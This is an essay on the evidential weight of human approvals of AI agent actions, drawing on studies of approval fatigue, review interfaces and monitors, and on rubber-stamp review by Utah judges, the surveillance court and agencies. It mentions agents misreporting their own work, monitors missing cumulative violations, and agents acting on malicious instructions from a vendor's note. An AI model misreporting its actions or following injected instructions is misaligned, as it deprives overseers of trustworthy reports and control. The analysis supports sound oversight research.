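A second reviewer is useful only to the extent that she catches errors the first one misses, and her accuracy on her own can be a poor guide to that. In medicine, where hospitals are starting to use AI models as a second opinion, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, point out that two models can both be 90% accurate while one errs on the same cases as the doctors and the other catches the doctors' mistakes. They propose that a hospital record the doctor's unaided diagnosis and the model's diagnosis of the same cases, score both against a reference standard, and count how often each was wrong alone and how often both were wrong.

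In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the doctor is wrong in 8.0%, only the model in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%. The doctor's total error rate is therefore 9.5% and the model's 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.71% of cases (0.095 × 0.075), so they fail together about twice as often as they would by chance. The model still catches most of the doctor's mistakes, whereas the people in Anthropic's experiment caught very few of the check's mistakes. A second opinion can still be useful when errors are positively correlated, though less so than if they were independent.

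Reviewers' errors tend to overlap even when they work separately. In 1986 the computer scientists Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of one program. As Amoei and colleagues recount, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. One reason for overlap is that some inputs are hard for everybody, and another is shared training. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI model reviewing code from a model of the same family has much the same blind spots, so the chance that both miss an error can approach the chance that one does.

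Reviewers can also become less independent when they see each other's answers. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases in which an AI model answered either before or after the doctor. When the model answered second, it repeated every diagnosis on the doctor's list in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. People are open to the same influence. Amoei and colleagues also cite a trial in which physicians who received wrong recommendations from a model lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy, despite 20 hours of training in the use of AI. A manager who sees "checked, no problems found" above the Approve button is therefore likely to add less to the review than one who has to judge the request before seeing that result.

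When reviewers' errors overlap less, adding reviewers can help a lot. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but all the reviewers together caught 93. All seven missed errors were ones where Litvak had deleted information rather than inserted a mistake. He did not count false alarms, so a is unknown. A group that rejects a paper whenever any member objects will have a lower b than each member, but also a lower a.

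Agreement between reviewers does not show how much they have all missed. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) illustrates this with an invented conference, where three AI reviewers pick out promising papers and human experts accept 120 of those picked. Among the accepted papers that the third reviewer did not pick, the first reviewer alone found 30, the second alone found 30, and both found 6. If the first two searched independently, all three missed about 30 × 30/6 = 150 other good papers, and more if the first two tend to notice the same ones. In either case, the three reviewers found at most about 120 of 270 good papers, or 44%. The only way to confirm what they missed is to check a sample of the papers that none of them picked. For approvals, that means auditing some of the actions that every reviewer let through.

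### Approval fatigue

The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is an example of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to requests the more of them they receive. Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, says in an article by The Next Web that reviewers do a good job at first, then an okay one, and soon a poor one. He compares them to nurses who answer every alarm on their first day but, after weeks of false alarms, miss a real emergency.

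Many users eventually stop reviewing what agents do. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off the approval prompts or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports about agents and files and traces 105 of them partly to problems with user review. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt had shown a command without making its effect clear. For example, a request to run a short script looks routine whatever the script contains.

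A long run of approvals is weak evidence that the user trusts the agent or wants it to continue in the same way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver. A system that learned permissions from past approvals could keep allowing actions that the user approved only because they were tired.

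Tiredness is not the only explanation, because a sensible reviewer also checks less when errors are rare. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models this as a search. If a draft contains an error, the chance of missing it after V minutes of checking is e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find an error that is there. A missed error costs c minutes of trouble later, and a caught one costs R minutes to fix. Each extra minute of checking is worth less than the one before, so the reviewer should stop when the next minute costs more than it saves. If a share q of drafts is wrong, that happens when

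b = e^(−V/κ) = q†/q, where q† = κ/(c − R).

If q is below q†, checking doesn't pay at all, and b = 1.

In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, fixing it takes 10, and missing it means losing 600, so q† is about 0.85%. Suppose the reviewer never rejects a right draft, so a = 1. With an agent that gets 10% of drafts wrong, she should check each for about 12 minutes, and her approval has a weight of nearly 12. With an agent that gets 1% wrong, she should check each for about 50 seconds, and the weight drops to 1.2. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. As the agent improves, her approval provides less evidence that a draft is right, and eventually none.

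In this model a b of 0.85, about the same as the testers', can be a reasonable choice. But the numbers are illustrative, and the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test took seconds to read. The model also assumes that the reviewer knows the true error rate. Lijo tested what happens when a reviewer is given the wrong rate, using an AI that checked figures in short financial briefs. When he gave it the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When he told it that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. The test used one AI model with explicit instructions about costs, so it is not direct evidence about people. But a person who has just approved fifty harmless commands has some reason to think dangerous ones are rare, and she cannot easily find out if she is wrong.

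*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource and argues that sending her too many risky actions can make the whole system less safe. Even if an extra request is worth checking on its own, it may make every later approval weaker evidence that the decision is right.

### Permitted steps and forbidden results

Even an alert reviewer with plenty of time cannot catch an error that the screen does not show. Most approval prompts show only the next step, so they would not reveal what was wrong with sending report.csv to the auditor, or that several purchases, each within a budget, together exceed it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* uses the term "cumulative authorization failure" for a case in which permitted steps add up to a forbidden result. This differs from a local violation, such as a payment to a banned recipient, which anyone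 can recognize from the action's details.

If the last step looks the same on screen whether the whole workflow is permitted or forbidden, the reviewer is equally likely to approve it in both cases, so a = b however careful she is. Zhao and colleagues' proof about identical records works in the same way. Software has the same limit. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes a monitor that tracks earlier steps and which files came from which. The monitor detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations, but only 16 without its memory of what had already happened.

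In one study of how much better people do with more information, 80 volunteers reviewed actions proposed by an agent. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions, for 960 in all. Half of the proposed actions broke the user's rules. The first interface was an ordinary prompt with a short description of the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also included the user's original instructions and a full chronological log of earlier steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but connected them in a summary of consequences, which included what the action would do given the earlier steps, but not whether it was allowed.

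| Interface | Legitimate actions approved (a) | Unsafe actions approved (b) | a/b | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 91.7% | 55.0% | 1.67 | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 90.0% | 43.3% | 2.08 | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 87.5% | 32.5% | 2.69 | 38.6 s |
| Summary of consequences | 85.8% | 24.2% | 3.55 | 33.2 s |

The evidential weight of an approval was more than twice as high with the summary as with the ordinary prompt. If 1 action in 100 were wrong, the error rate among approved actions would be about 0.6% with the ordinary prompt and about 0.28% with the summary. But people also approved fewer legitimate actions with the summary, 85.8% instead of 91.7%. Per thousand requests, the summary would lead to about 58 more needless refusals and stop about 3 more unsafe actions. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse it is to let an unsafe action through than to refuse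 a legitimate one.

Most of the improvement came from giving people the information, and the further gain from organizing it is uncertain. After adjustment for the type of task and other differences, people with the summary approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe actions than people with the log, but the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Only 20 people used each interface, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance. The summary also did not seem to help when a violation depended on a chain of several intermediate steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such actions with each interface, perhaps because one sentence is too short to convey the chain.

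These volunteers made a dozen decisions each and encountered violations half the time, so they had little chance to tire. In ordinary work, where violations are rare, b would probably be higher for all four interfaces. The researchers also assumed that the summaries were accurate. If the monitor misses a violation, the summary may reassure the reviewer about an action she would otherwise have questioned. The researchers have not yet tested whether people notice wrong summaries.

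### What gives an approval more weight

Anthropic's figures and the theory of fatigue both suggest that sending people fewer requests would help. But Yan (2026) found in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that it doesn't help automatically. In her experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the task required, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling. Those who had to decide on every action approved 94.1% of the required ones and 40.3% of the excessive ones. The ratio of these rates gives a weight of about 2.3.

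A second group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for kinds of action such as spending money or deleting things. They received 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, yet they approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they put off most of the decisions until later. For a third group, an AI model let eight required actions through and referred the other ten to participants, who approved 46.1% of the seven that were excessive. The comparison with the rule-writers is imperfect because the rule-writers saw only the requests that their own rules sent to them, and Yan added some participants to that group after the random assignment. Still, neither way of reducing requests made people more discerning about those that remained.

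Part of the problem may be that Yan classed an action as excessive if the assigned task did not call for it. Most people in all three groups let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and some may have bought the $12 travel insurance because they thought it was a good idea. For a real user spending her own money, agreeing to buy the insurance could make the purchase right, as with the truck customer's payroll figure. The measured b therefore includes both actions people approved by oversight and actions they approved because they had changed their minds about what they wanted.

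Another option is to ask users to approve plans. Users seem to engage with plans more, going by the 39% they rejected, though Anthropic does not say whether the rejected plans were worse than the accepted ones. A plan also shows how the steps fit together, which helps with cumulative failures, but it leaves out the details. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a single action. Approving "pay off the truck loan" may be good evidence that paying it off is sensible, but it is no evidence that $33,953.34 is the correct amount. For errors of that kind, a = b again, and another check is needed to catch them, such as comparing the amount with the loan balance.

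Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use agents every day and found that they set limits beforehand, plan with the agent, watch it work and review the result afterwards. A study of Anthropic's usage data, summarized in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, found that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. They may be overseeing it more effectively than beginners who answer every prompt, although the number of interruptions does not show whether they stop the right actions. According to the summary in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* that the choice of strategy affected how many problematic actions users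 met more than it affected their ability to correct them.

Evidence assembled for reviewers helps, but it can also make them overconfident. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, designed an interface that listed a task's requirements, marked whether the agent had met each one and linked every mark to the relevant screenshot. Twelve people tried both this interface and an ordinary record of the agent's steps when judging whether answers were correct. They took 230 seconds on average to find errors with the new interface and 271 with the record, but their overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, which could easily be chance. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the record. Some of the marks were wrong because they reflected the agent's mistaken account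 of what it had done. The interface in the other study took its facts from an independent monitor, which avoids that error.

Confidence is a poor sign of a good review. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote code containing a hidden defect. The code passed the automatic tests, but the participants knew that those tests covered only basic functions. They submitted 43 of 71 such programs with the defect still in them, so b was about 0.61. For 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the program was correct at 4 or 5 out of 5. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients also missed most of the planted errors, catching only about a quarter to a third.

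A recent failure can make reviewers more attentive, though perhaps not for long. The programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one faultless task came in between. These numbers are small, but they fit the idea that people relax as soon as things go well. A firm could try to keep reviewers alert by planting known errors among real requests, which would also give it a running estimate of b.

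Time spent reviewing also matters, though it is hard to say how much. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the difference is probably time spent fixing the defect. How long participants stopped typing, presumably to read or think, was a better sign of careful review. In the study of approval interfaces, people took longer to decide with the full log than with the summary and were no more accurate, so extra time is not enough if reviewers spend it piecing together a history that software could have assembled for them.

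Good review would still take more time than most people now give it. The participants in Yan's study who decided on every action spent about eight seconds on each. With the summary of consequences, the median decision took 33 seconds. A developer with a hundred requests a day would need 13 minutes at the first pace and 55 at the second.

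## Rubber-stamp review in courts and agencies

A rubber stamp is a reviewer who is about equally likely to approve a right decision and a wrong one. Critics often apply the term to courts and regulators just because they approve nearly every application, but other kinds of reviewer can have the same approval rate. A careful reviewer may receive almost no bad applications, because applicants know the standard and don't bother with hopeless requests. Another may ask questions that lead applicants to fix or withdraw weak applications before she decides. A third may defer to an earlier reviewer who has done the job well.

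Suppose that four reviewers each receive 1,000 applications and approve 980 of them:

| Reviewer | Bad applications at first | What happens to them | Bad applications approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber stamp | 50 | She refuses 20 applications at random, and one of those is bad. | 49 |
| Careful reviewer with good applicants | 20 | She refuses all 20. | 0 |
| Reviewer who asks questions | 50 | Applicants fix 30 after her questions, and she refuses the other 20. | 0 |
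| Reviewer who defers | 50 | An earlier reviewer gets 30 fixed and objects to 20. She refuses those 20 without reading anything. | 0 |

All four reviewers approve 98% of cases, but 5% of the rubber stamp's approvals are wrong, and none of the others' are. The reviewer who defers is an awkward case because her signature adds nothing to the earlier review. If the earlier reviewer became careless, she would approve his mistakes.

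An approval rate also depends on which version of each application is counted. The reviewer who asks questions approves 98% of applications in their final form, but only 95% as first written.

### Search warrants in Utah

Police in the United States generally need a judge's warrant to search a home. An officer submits a sworn statement of the facts, called an affidavit, and the judge decides whether it establishes probable cause. This roughly means good reason to believe that the search will find evidence of a crime. De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, analysed 33,465 warrant applications that officers in Utah submitted electronically between March 2017 and January 2020. Nearly 120 judges reviewed them.

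Excluding applications that officers withdrew, the judges approved just over 93% on first submission and 98% eventually. With withdrawals included, the figures are 90% and 97%. About 70% of the applications that failed the first time later succeeded. Perhaps the judges' objections led officers to supply missing evidence, but officers may have changed very little. Nobody can now check, because the researchers could obtain the text of approved applications only, and Utah's agencies do not keep the others for long.

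The approval rate could not show how carefully judges were reading, so de Figueiredo and colleagues examined timestamps. Utah's system logs when a judge first opens an application and when she decides. The median review took three minutes, and one in ten approvals took less than a minute. The median denial took nearly seven minutes. The researchers infer that judges expect to approve and slow down only when something looks wrong, though judges must also give a reason for a denial, which takes time.

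The median approved affidavit has 979 words and would take an average adult about four minutes to read. Judges probably read legal documents faster, and they can skip the standard wording. To allow for this, the researchers used a language model to pick out the factual part of each affidavit and considered reading speeds of up to 650 words a minute. They conclude that judges skimmed or did not fully read at least half of the affidavits they approved.

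The fastest approvals are the most suspicious. Excluding drink-driving cases and resubmissions, judges approved 1,863 applications within a minute, and these were no shorter than the rest. Their median length was 1,008 words and the median review took 43 seconds, which implies a reading speed of about 1,400 words a minute. If the judges read only the facts, a median of 438 words, the speed drops to about 600 words a minute. A judge could skim at that speed but would have no time left to think about the application.

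The researchers also found that the correlation between an affidavit's length and the time spent on it was only 0.069, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. In UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, de Figueiredo says this suggests "perfunctory reading". The correlation is weaker evidence of that than it looks, because a few very long review times can hide a relationship that holds for the other cases. One approval took 43 hours, presumably because the judge opened the application and left it. When the researchers controlled for the type of case, the district, the time and the judge's background, every 600 extra words went with about one extra minute of review.

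Court officials had already offered two innocent explanations for short reviews in The Salt Lake Tribune's *New data show Utah judges are often spending less than three minutes* (2018). They said a judge needs little time for an application that she refused earlier and the officer has since corrected, or for one of several that share the same facts. De Figueiredo and colleagues tested both explanations. The median approval took 2 minutes 50 seconds. Excluding resubmissions raised the median by three seconds, and excluding near-duplicates lowered it by about ten seconds. Excluding drink-driving cases, which mostly follow a template, raised it to 3 minutes 11 seconds.

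Short reviews matter less if the decisions are still right, so the researchers read 231 randomly chosen applications that judges had approved. They expected most to be sound but found several with very thin grounds. In one, officers had found a stolen gun under a car seat and asked for DNA samples from two people without explaining what the DNA would help prove. The researchers also read 40 of the applications that judges had approved within a minute. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a no-knock night-time search that the officer had justified in nearly 2,700 words. Another took 39 seconds to approve a form that an officer had apparently filled in wrongly. The resulting warrant let police seize a rose gold iPhone with a clear case and a broken screen protector, but did not name its owner or a place to search.

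These cases prove that judges sometimes approve defective applications, but they do not show how often, because the researchers do not report how many of the 231 were defective. Even that number would give only the error rate among approved applications. Calculating how likely a judge is to approve a defective application would also require the number of defective applications that judges refused.

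De Figueiredo and colleagues say they do not know how long a review should take or what share of applications deserves approval. Their data come from one state and end in January 2020. The recorded times are more likely to be too long than too short, because the clock keeps running if a judge is interrupted. However, some judges reported that the software had logged them out partway through a review. The researchers found no sign that this restarted the clock, but they say their version of the data would probably not show a restart.

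The Utah judiciary disputes the findings. It told KSL NewsRadio that it had pointed out inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication, and that the researchers chose not to make its suggested corrections (*Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions*, 2026). KSL does not report what the inaccuracies were, so it is hard to judge how much they matter.

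The judiciary also said that, by its own data, judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant. That is consistent with a median of three minutes, because a few very long reviews can raise an average substantially. The researchers' average was nearly 23 minutes, or about nine after they removed seventeen reviews that supposedly lasted more than 60 hours.

### The surveillance court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether the FBI may secretly monitor or search people it suspects of spying or terrorism. Only the government appears before the court, and most targets never get a chance to challenge the order.

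In 2025, according to the Department of Justice (2026), the government filed 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance. The court approved all of them and modified eight. But the court has a chance to object before an application is final. The government must submit a proposed version at least seven days before it wants the matter heard, and often revises it in response to the court's questions.

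The federal courts' administrative office therefore counts proposed applications, including those for physical searches only. There were 257 in 2025:

| Outcome | Applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Granted as proposed | 157 | 61% |
| Modified | 82 | 32% |
| Denied in part | 15 | 6% |
| Denied in full | 3 | 1% |

The court thus approved 100% of final applications for electronic surveillance, 99% of all proposals at least in part, and 61% of proposals without changes. It changed or refused 100 of the 257 proposals, so its judges were not signing everything unread. But the Department of Justice does not describe the changes, which could range from correcting an address to dropping a target.

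### The Woods Procedures

The surveillance court can question what the government writes in an application, but it relies on the government to get the facts right. In November 2000 the court raised concerns about errors in 75 applications. The FBI responded in April 2001 with the Woods Procedures, a set of checks meant to make applications "scrupulously accurate". The agent in charge of a case has to compile a file with a document supporting every factual statement in the application. The agent signs a form, and a supervisor reviews the file and signs too.

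In 2019 the Justice Department's Inspector General found significant errors or omissions in all four applications to monitor one American. To check whether the problem was more widespread, the office selected 29 applications that the court had approved between fiscal years 2015 and 2019, according to its *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021). The FBI could not find the original file for four of them. In March 2020 the auditors reported apparent errors or facts without adequate support in each of the other 25.

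The Justice Department later told the court that the 29 applications contained 209 errors. In another 209 places, the files lacked a supporting document that the FBI later found elsewhere. At least 183 of more than 7,000 applications from January 2015 to March 2020 had missing, destroyed or incomplete files.

Supervisors were supposed to confirm that the file supported every statement, but the files generally did not show how thoroughly they had checked. Their signatures were therefore little evidence that they had done so. Several more layers of FBI supervisors and government lawyers also approved each application before it reached the court, but they mostly worked from the agent's account of the facts and were poorly placed to catch an error in it.

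If the procedures were meant to ensure that every fact was right, they failed in every application with a surviving file. But the Justice Department considered only four of the 209 errors material, and FBI and Justice Department officials told the court that many were typos or similarly small mistakes. So most of the applications may have deserved approval despite their errors. However, the department was judging its own applications, and the Inspector General did not assess how much each error mattered.

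The audit also cannot show how many errors the procedures prevented. The auditors sampled only finished applications, so they did not see errors that agents or supervisors had already corrected. Without the checks, there might have been many more than seven errors per application.

Better filing would have solved only part of the problem, because a file can support every statement in an application even when the application omits a fact that would have changed the judge's mind. Signed logs of an AI agent's actions have the same weakness.

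### Regulators accused of rubber-stamping

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) decides whether companies may build natural gas pipelines across state lines. In 2020 a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives criticized it for approving more than 99% of pipeline applications over two decades. Opponents of a pipeline had already cited FERC's approval rate as evidence of bias in *NO Gas Pipeline v. FERC* (2014). The appeals court was not persuaded, reasoning that companies choose which applications to spend money on and that an agency is not biased merely because it finds merit in the ones they choose. FERC staff and local landowners can also object to a route in a pre-filing stage, before the company applies, and the approval rate does not reflect any changes made then.

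These are reasonable explanations of a high approval rate, but they do not show that FERC examines applications carefully. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. FERC* (2021), the same court annulled the approval of a pipeline near St. Louis. FERC had accepted a single contract between the developer and a sister company as proof that the region needed the pipeline, although demand for gas there was flat. FERC approved the pipeline again in 2022. The ruling is good evidence that the first review was inadequate. It does not show that the pipeline was unnecessary or how common such reviews are.

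The dispute over the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is about deference. In May 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14300, which requires the NRC to create a faster approval route for reactor designs that the Department of Energy or the Department of Defense has tested and shown to work safely. Under the order, the NRC must concentrate on risks from the new use of a design and not revisit those the departments have already addressed. In July, E&E News reported that a Department of Government Efficiency representative had told NRC leaders to expect to "rubber stamp" such designs.

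The case for the order is that testing the same thing twice causes delay and adds little safety. This depends on what the first tests covered. A short trial at a remote site may reveal little about decades of operation near a city. The NRC's approval rate will not show whether the earlier tests were adequate, because an agency that defers to them will approve nearly every design regardless.

### Signs of real review

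One sign of real review is that people take longer over harder cases. Utah's fastest approvals do not show this, since their affidavits were as long as the others. But speed can also come from experience. Judges who had worked as criminal defence lawyers were about two minutes faster on average, after adjustment for other factors, perhaps because they knew which defects to look for. De Figueiredo and colleagues point out that a compulsory minimum review time would make officers wait longer but might not make judges read more.

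Requests for amendments are stronger evidence, because a reviewer usually has to read an application to find something wrong with it. The number of requests is not enough, though, since the changes could be trivial. Someone has to compare the first draft with the final version, which is impossible if nobody keeps the first draft.

Differences between reviewers can also reveal errors. If one judge would approve all of a set of applications and another only 80%, they disagree on a fifth of them, and one judge is wrong in each of those cases, though the comparison does not show which. In Utah, some judges approved nearly everything while colleagues in the same district approved less than 80%. Maximo Langer, who reviewed the study for the website Jotwell, finds this troubling. Most judges refuse at least 4% or 5% of applications, so those who refuse none are probably overlooking problems.

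De Figueiredo and colleagues also see the variation as evidence that judges are not all rubber stamps. It shows that some are stricter than others, but a strict judge is useful only if she refuses the right applications. The judges may also have seen different mixes of cases, since several officers told the researchers that they held applications back until a judge they preferred was on duty.

Errors discovered later are the most direct evidence, but only if somebody looks for them. Defence lawyers in Utah can challenge a warrant once a case reaches court, and state officials describe this as a check on the system. Judge James Blanch told The Salt Lake Tribune that he had seen two such challenges in six years. Steve Burton, who led the state's association of defence lawyers, thought they were rare because judges are reluctant to overrule a colleague. He was more worried about searches that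 find nothing, since those cases never reach a court. In the surveillance court, where targets usually cannot challenge an order, only an audit revealed how common the errors were.

De Figueiredo and colleagues suggest random audits, in which other judges re-examine a sample of decisions. The sample should include refusals. Suppose a judge approves 980 of 1,000 applications and refuses 20. An auditor rereads 98 of the approvals and finds two that she should have refused, which suggests about 20 bad applications among the 980. The auditor also rereads all the refusals and agrees with 16. The judge then approved about 20 of 36 bad applications, or 56%, and nearly all of the good ones, so her approval multiplied the odds that an application was good by about 1.8. These estimates are rough because the auditor found only two bad approvals, and the share of bad applications she approved could be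 from about 10% to 80%.

A firm could audit the people who approve its AI agent's actions in the same way. It would have to keep both the requests they rejected and the ones they approved, and draw a large enough sample of each.

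## The official who signs and the person who decides

People often approve decisions that they did not make, but an audit of approvals assumes that the approver is also the person who decided. For example, a minister signs a letter that a civil servant wrote, or a manager approves a payment after an AI agent has chosen the invoice, calculated the amount and set the date. The minister and the manager have formal authority, the right to decide, but the civil servant and the agent may have real authority, which is effective control over the outcome.

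### How control moves to the better informed

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew this distinction in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). In their model, a superior has the right to choose a project and a subordinate can propose one. At first neither knows what the projects are worth, but each can put effort into finding out. Some projects would be disastrous for both, so neither wants to pick at random. If the superior finds out, she picks her favourite. If only the subordinate finds out, he proposes his own favourite, and she accepts because it is better for her than doing nothing. If neither finds out, they undertake no project.

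The superior keeps the right to decide throughout, and nobody breaks a rule, but she controls the outcome only when she is informed. When she is not, she accepts the proposal because refusing it blindly would leave her worse off.

Let E be the chance that the superior learns what the projects are worth, and e the chance that the subordinate does. Her favourite project is worth G to her, and his favourite is worth αG to her, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely their interests align. Before she subtracts the cost of her own effort, she can expect

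E × G + (1 − E) × e × αG.

The first term covers cases where she is informed and chooses for herself, and the second covers cases where she is uninformed and accepts his proposal. Raising E by a small amount gains her (1 − αe)G times that amount, so checking is worth less to her when he is better informed or their interests are closer. His effort is worth less to him when she checks more, because it is wasted whenever she overrules him.

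This creates a trade-off between control and initiative. Suppose G is 100, α is 0.8, and the subordinate's effort falls as she checks more, so that e = 1 − E. If she never checks, he always has a proposal, and it is worth 80 to her. If she informs herself half the time, she gets 50 from those cases. In the other half he has a proposal only half the time, which adds 20. Her total is 70, before subtracting the effort of checking. She would have to inform herself in more than three quarters of cases to do better than if she never checked. Aghion and Tirole point out that a superior may gain from having more subordinates than she can supervise, since they know she will be too busy to interfere.

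Only half of this applies to AI agents. Checking an agent should reduce its initiative less than checking an employee would, because there is no obvious reason why software would search less thoroughly when its user often overrules it. The other half applies fully, because as an agent's proposals improve, its user has less reason to check them, and real authority moves to the agent even though the user still formally approves them. Lijo's model of a reviewer who checks less as errors become rarer gives the same result.

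The model also assumes that an informed subordinate never proposes anything worse for the superior than doing nothing. If that is true, the superior can sensibly accept proposals unread. The assumption is false for an agent that has picked up malicious instructions from a vendor's note, and a superior who accepts everything unread has no way to notice when this has happened.

### The Morgan cases

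American courts faced a version of this problem in a long dispute over fees at the Kansas City stockyards. In 1933 the Secretary of Agriculture set the maximum fees that livestock brokers there could charge. The brokers complained that he had signed the order without hearing or reading the evidence, relying instead on what his staff told him. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear," and the Supreme Court held that, if the complaint was true, the brokers had not received the full hearing that the statute required.

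He meant "hear" in a practical sense. An examiner may take the evidence, and subordinates may sift and analyse it, but the official who makes the decision must consider it himself. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the Court required the holder of formal authority to become informed enough to exercise it.

Lawyers questioned the Secretary, Henry Wallace, about whether he had considered the evidence himself. He testified that he had dipped into the bulky record to get its drift, read the brokers' brief and a transcript of the oral argument, and talked to his staff. When the case reached the Supreme Court for the fourth time, in 1941, the Court said that he should never have had to answer such questions. Lawyers cannot cross-examine a judge about how carefully she read the papers, and the Court thought that officials deserved the same respect.

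The first ruling gives people a right to a decision-maker who has considered the evidence, but the second usually stops them from finding out whether they had one. Courts instead apply the presumption of regularity, assuming that officials have properly done their duties unless there is clear evidence otherwise. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court said that where an agency has made formal findings, a challenger needs a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour before questioning officials about their thinking.

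There are good reasons to presume that official acts are regular. Most probably are, and agencies make so many decisions that senior officials could otherwise spend their working lives giving evidence about them. But the presumption also protects an official who signs whatever arrives on his desk. A challenger needs some proof that he read nothing before a court will let her look for more, and that proof is usually inside the agency. In 1974 a federal appeals court refused to let makers of food supplements question a new head of the Food and Drug Administration, who had signed long and complicated vitamin regulations within two weeks of taking office. He may have relied on good summaries, but the ruling left nobody able to check.

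Under the *Carltona* principle in British law, named after a 1943 case, a civil servant's decision counts as the minister's even if the minister never sees it, because the minister is accountable for it to Parliament. Courts make an exception if a statute requires the minister to decide personally. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from internment in Northern Ireland in the 1970s, because a junior minister had signed the order detaining him and there was no evidence that the Secretary of State had considered it, as the law required. In 2023, Parliament legislated to treat such orders as valid. Lawyers disagree about whether the principle could cover a decision by software, which, unlike a civil servant, is not accountable to the minister.

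### The cancelled humanities grants

A recent American case shows that the official who signs a decision may not be the person who makes it. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that pays for research, archives, museum exhibitions and similar work. Congress gave the agency's chairperson the power to award grants, but the chairperson must normally wait for a recommendation from the National Council on the Humanities before ruling on an application. The council consists of the chairperson and 26 private citizens chosen for their knowledge of the humanities or commitment to them.

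In early April 2025, more than 1,400 people and organizations received letters cancelling their NEH grants, worth over $100 million in total. The letters carried the name of the acting chairman, Michael McDonald. Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several grantees sued, and federal judge Colleen McMahon ruled for them on 7 May 2026. Her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* reconstructs what happened from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

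Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) first rated the grants awarded under President Biden by how closely they related to "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI) and the other subjects that President Trump had ordered agencies to stop supporting. On 12 March, the agency's leaders met Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two young men from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a unit in the President's office whose task was to cut spending. Neither had any experience of administering grants or judging work in the humanities. Fox had already searched the grants for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "equality" and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". The two men read the short project descriptions in a spreadsheet but none of the applications or expert reviews.

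Fox then looked for reasons to cancel grants that the agency's staff had not linked to DEI. He gave the grant descriptions to ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to begin with "Yes" or "No" and explain the answer in fewer than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a whaling museum's new pavilion, old radio recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra and a scholarly edition of ancient Roman laws. The government could not name one case in which Fox had disagreed with a "Yes" and spared the grant.

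Fox put ChatGPT's answers into the lists that went to McDonald, but nobody told McDonald where they came from. McDonald later testified that he had not known ChatGPT was used and did not think AI was an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel. On 31 March, Fox wrote to him that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top" and would prefer him to "remain on our side". Cavanaugh admitted under oath that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the claim was a tactic to speed things up.

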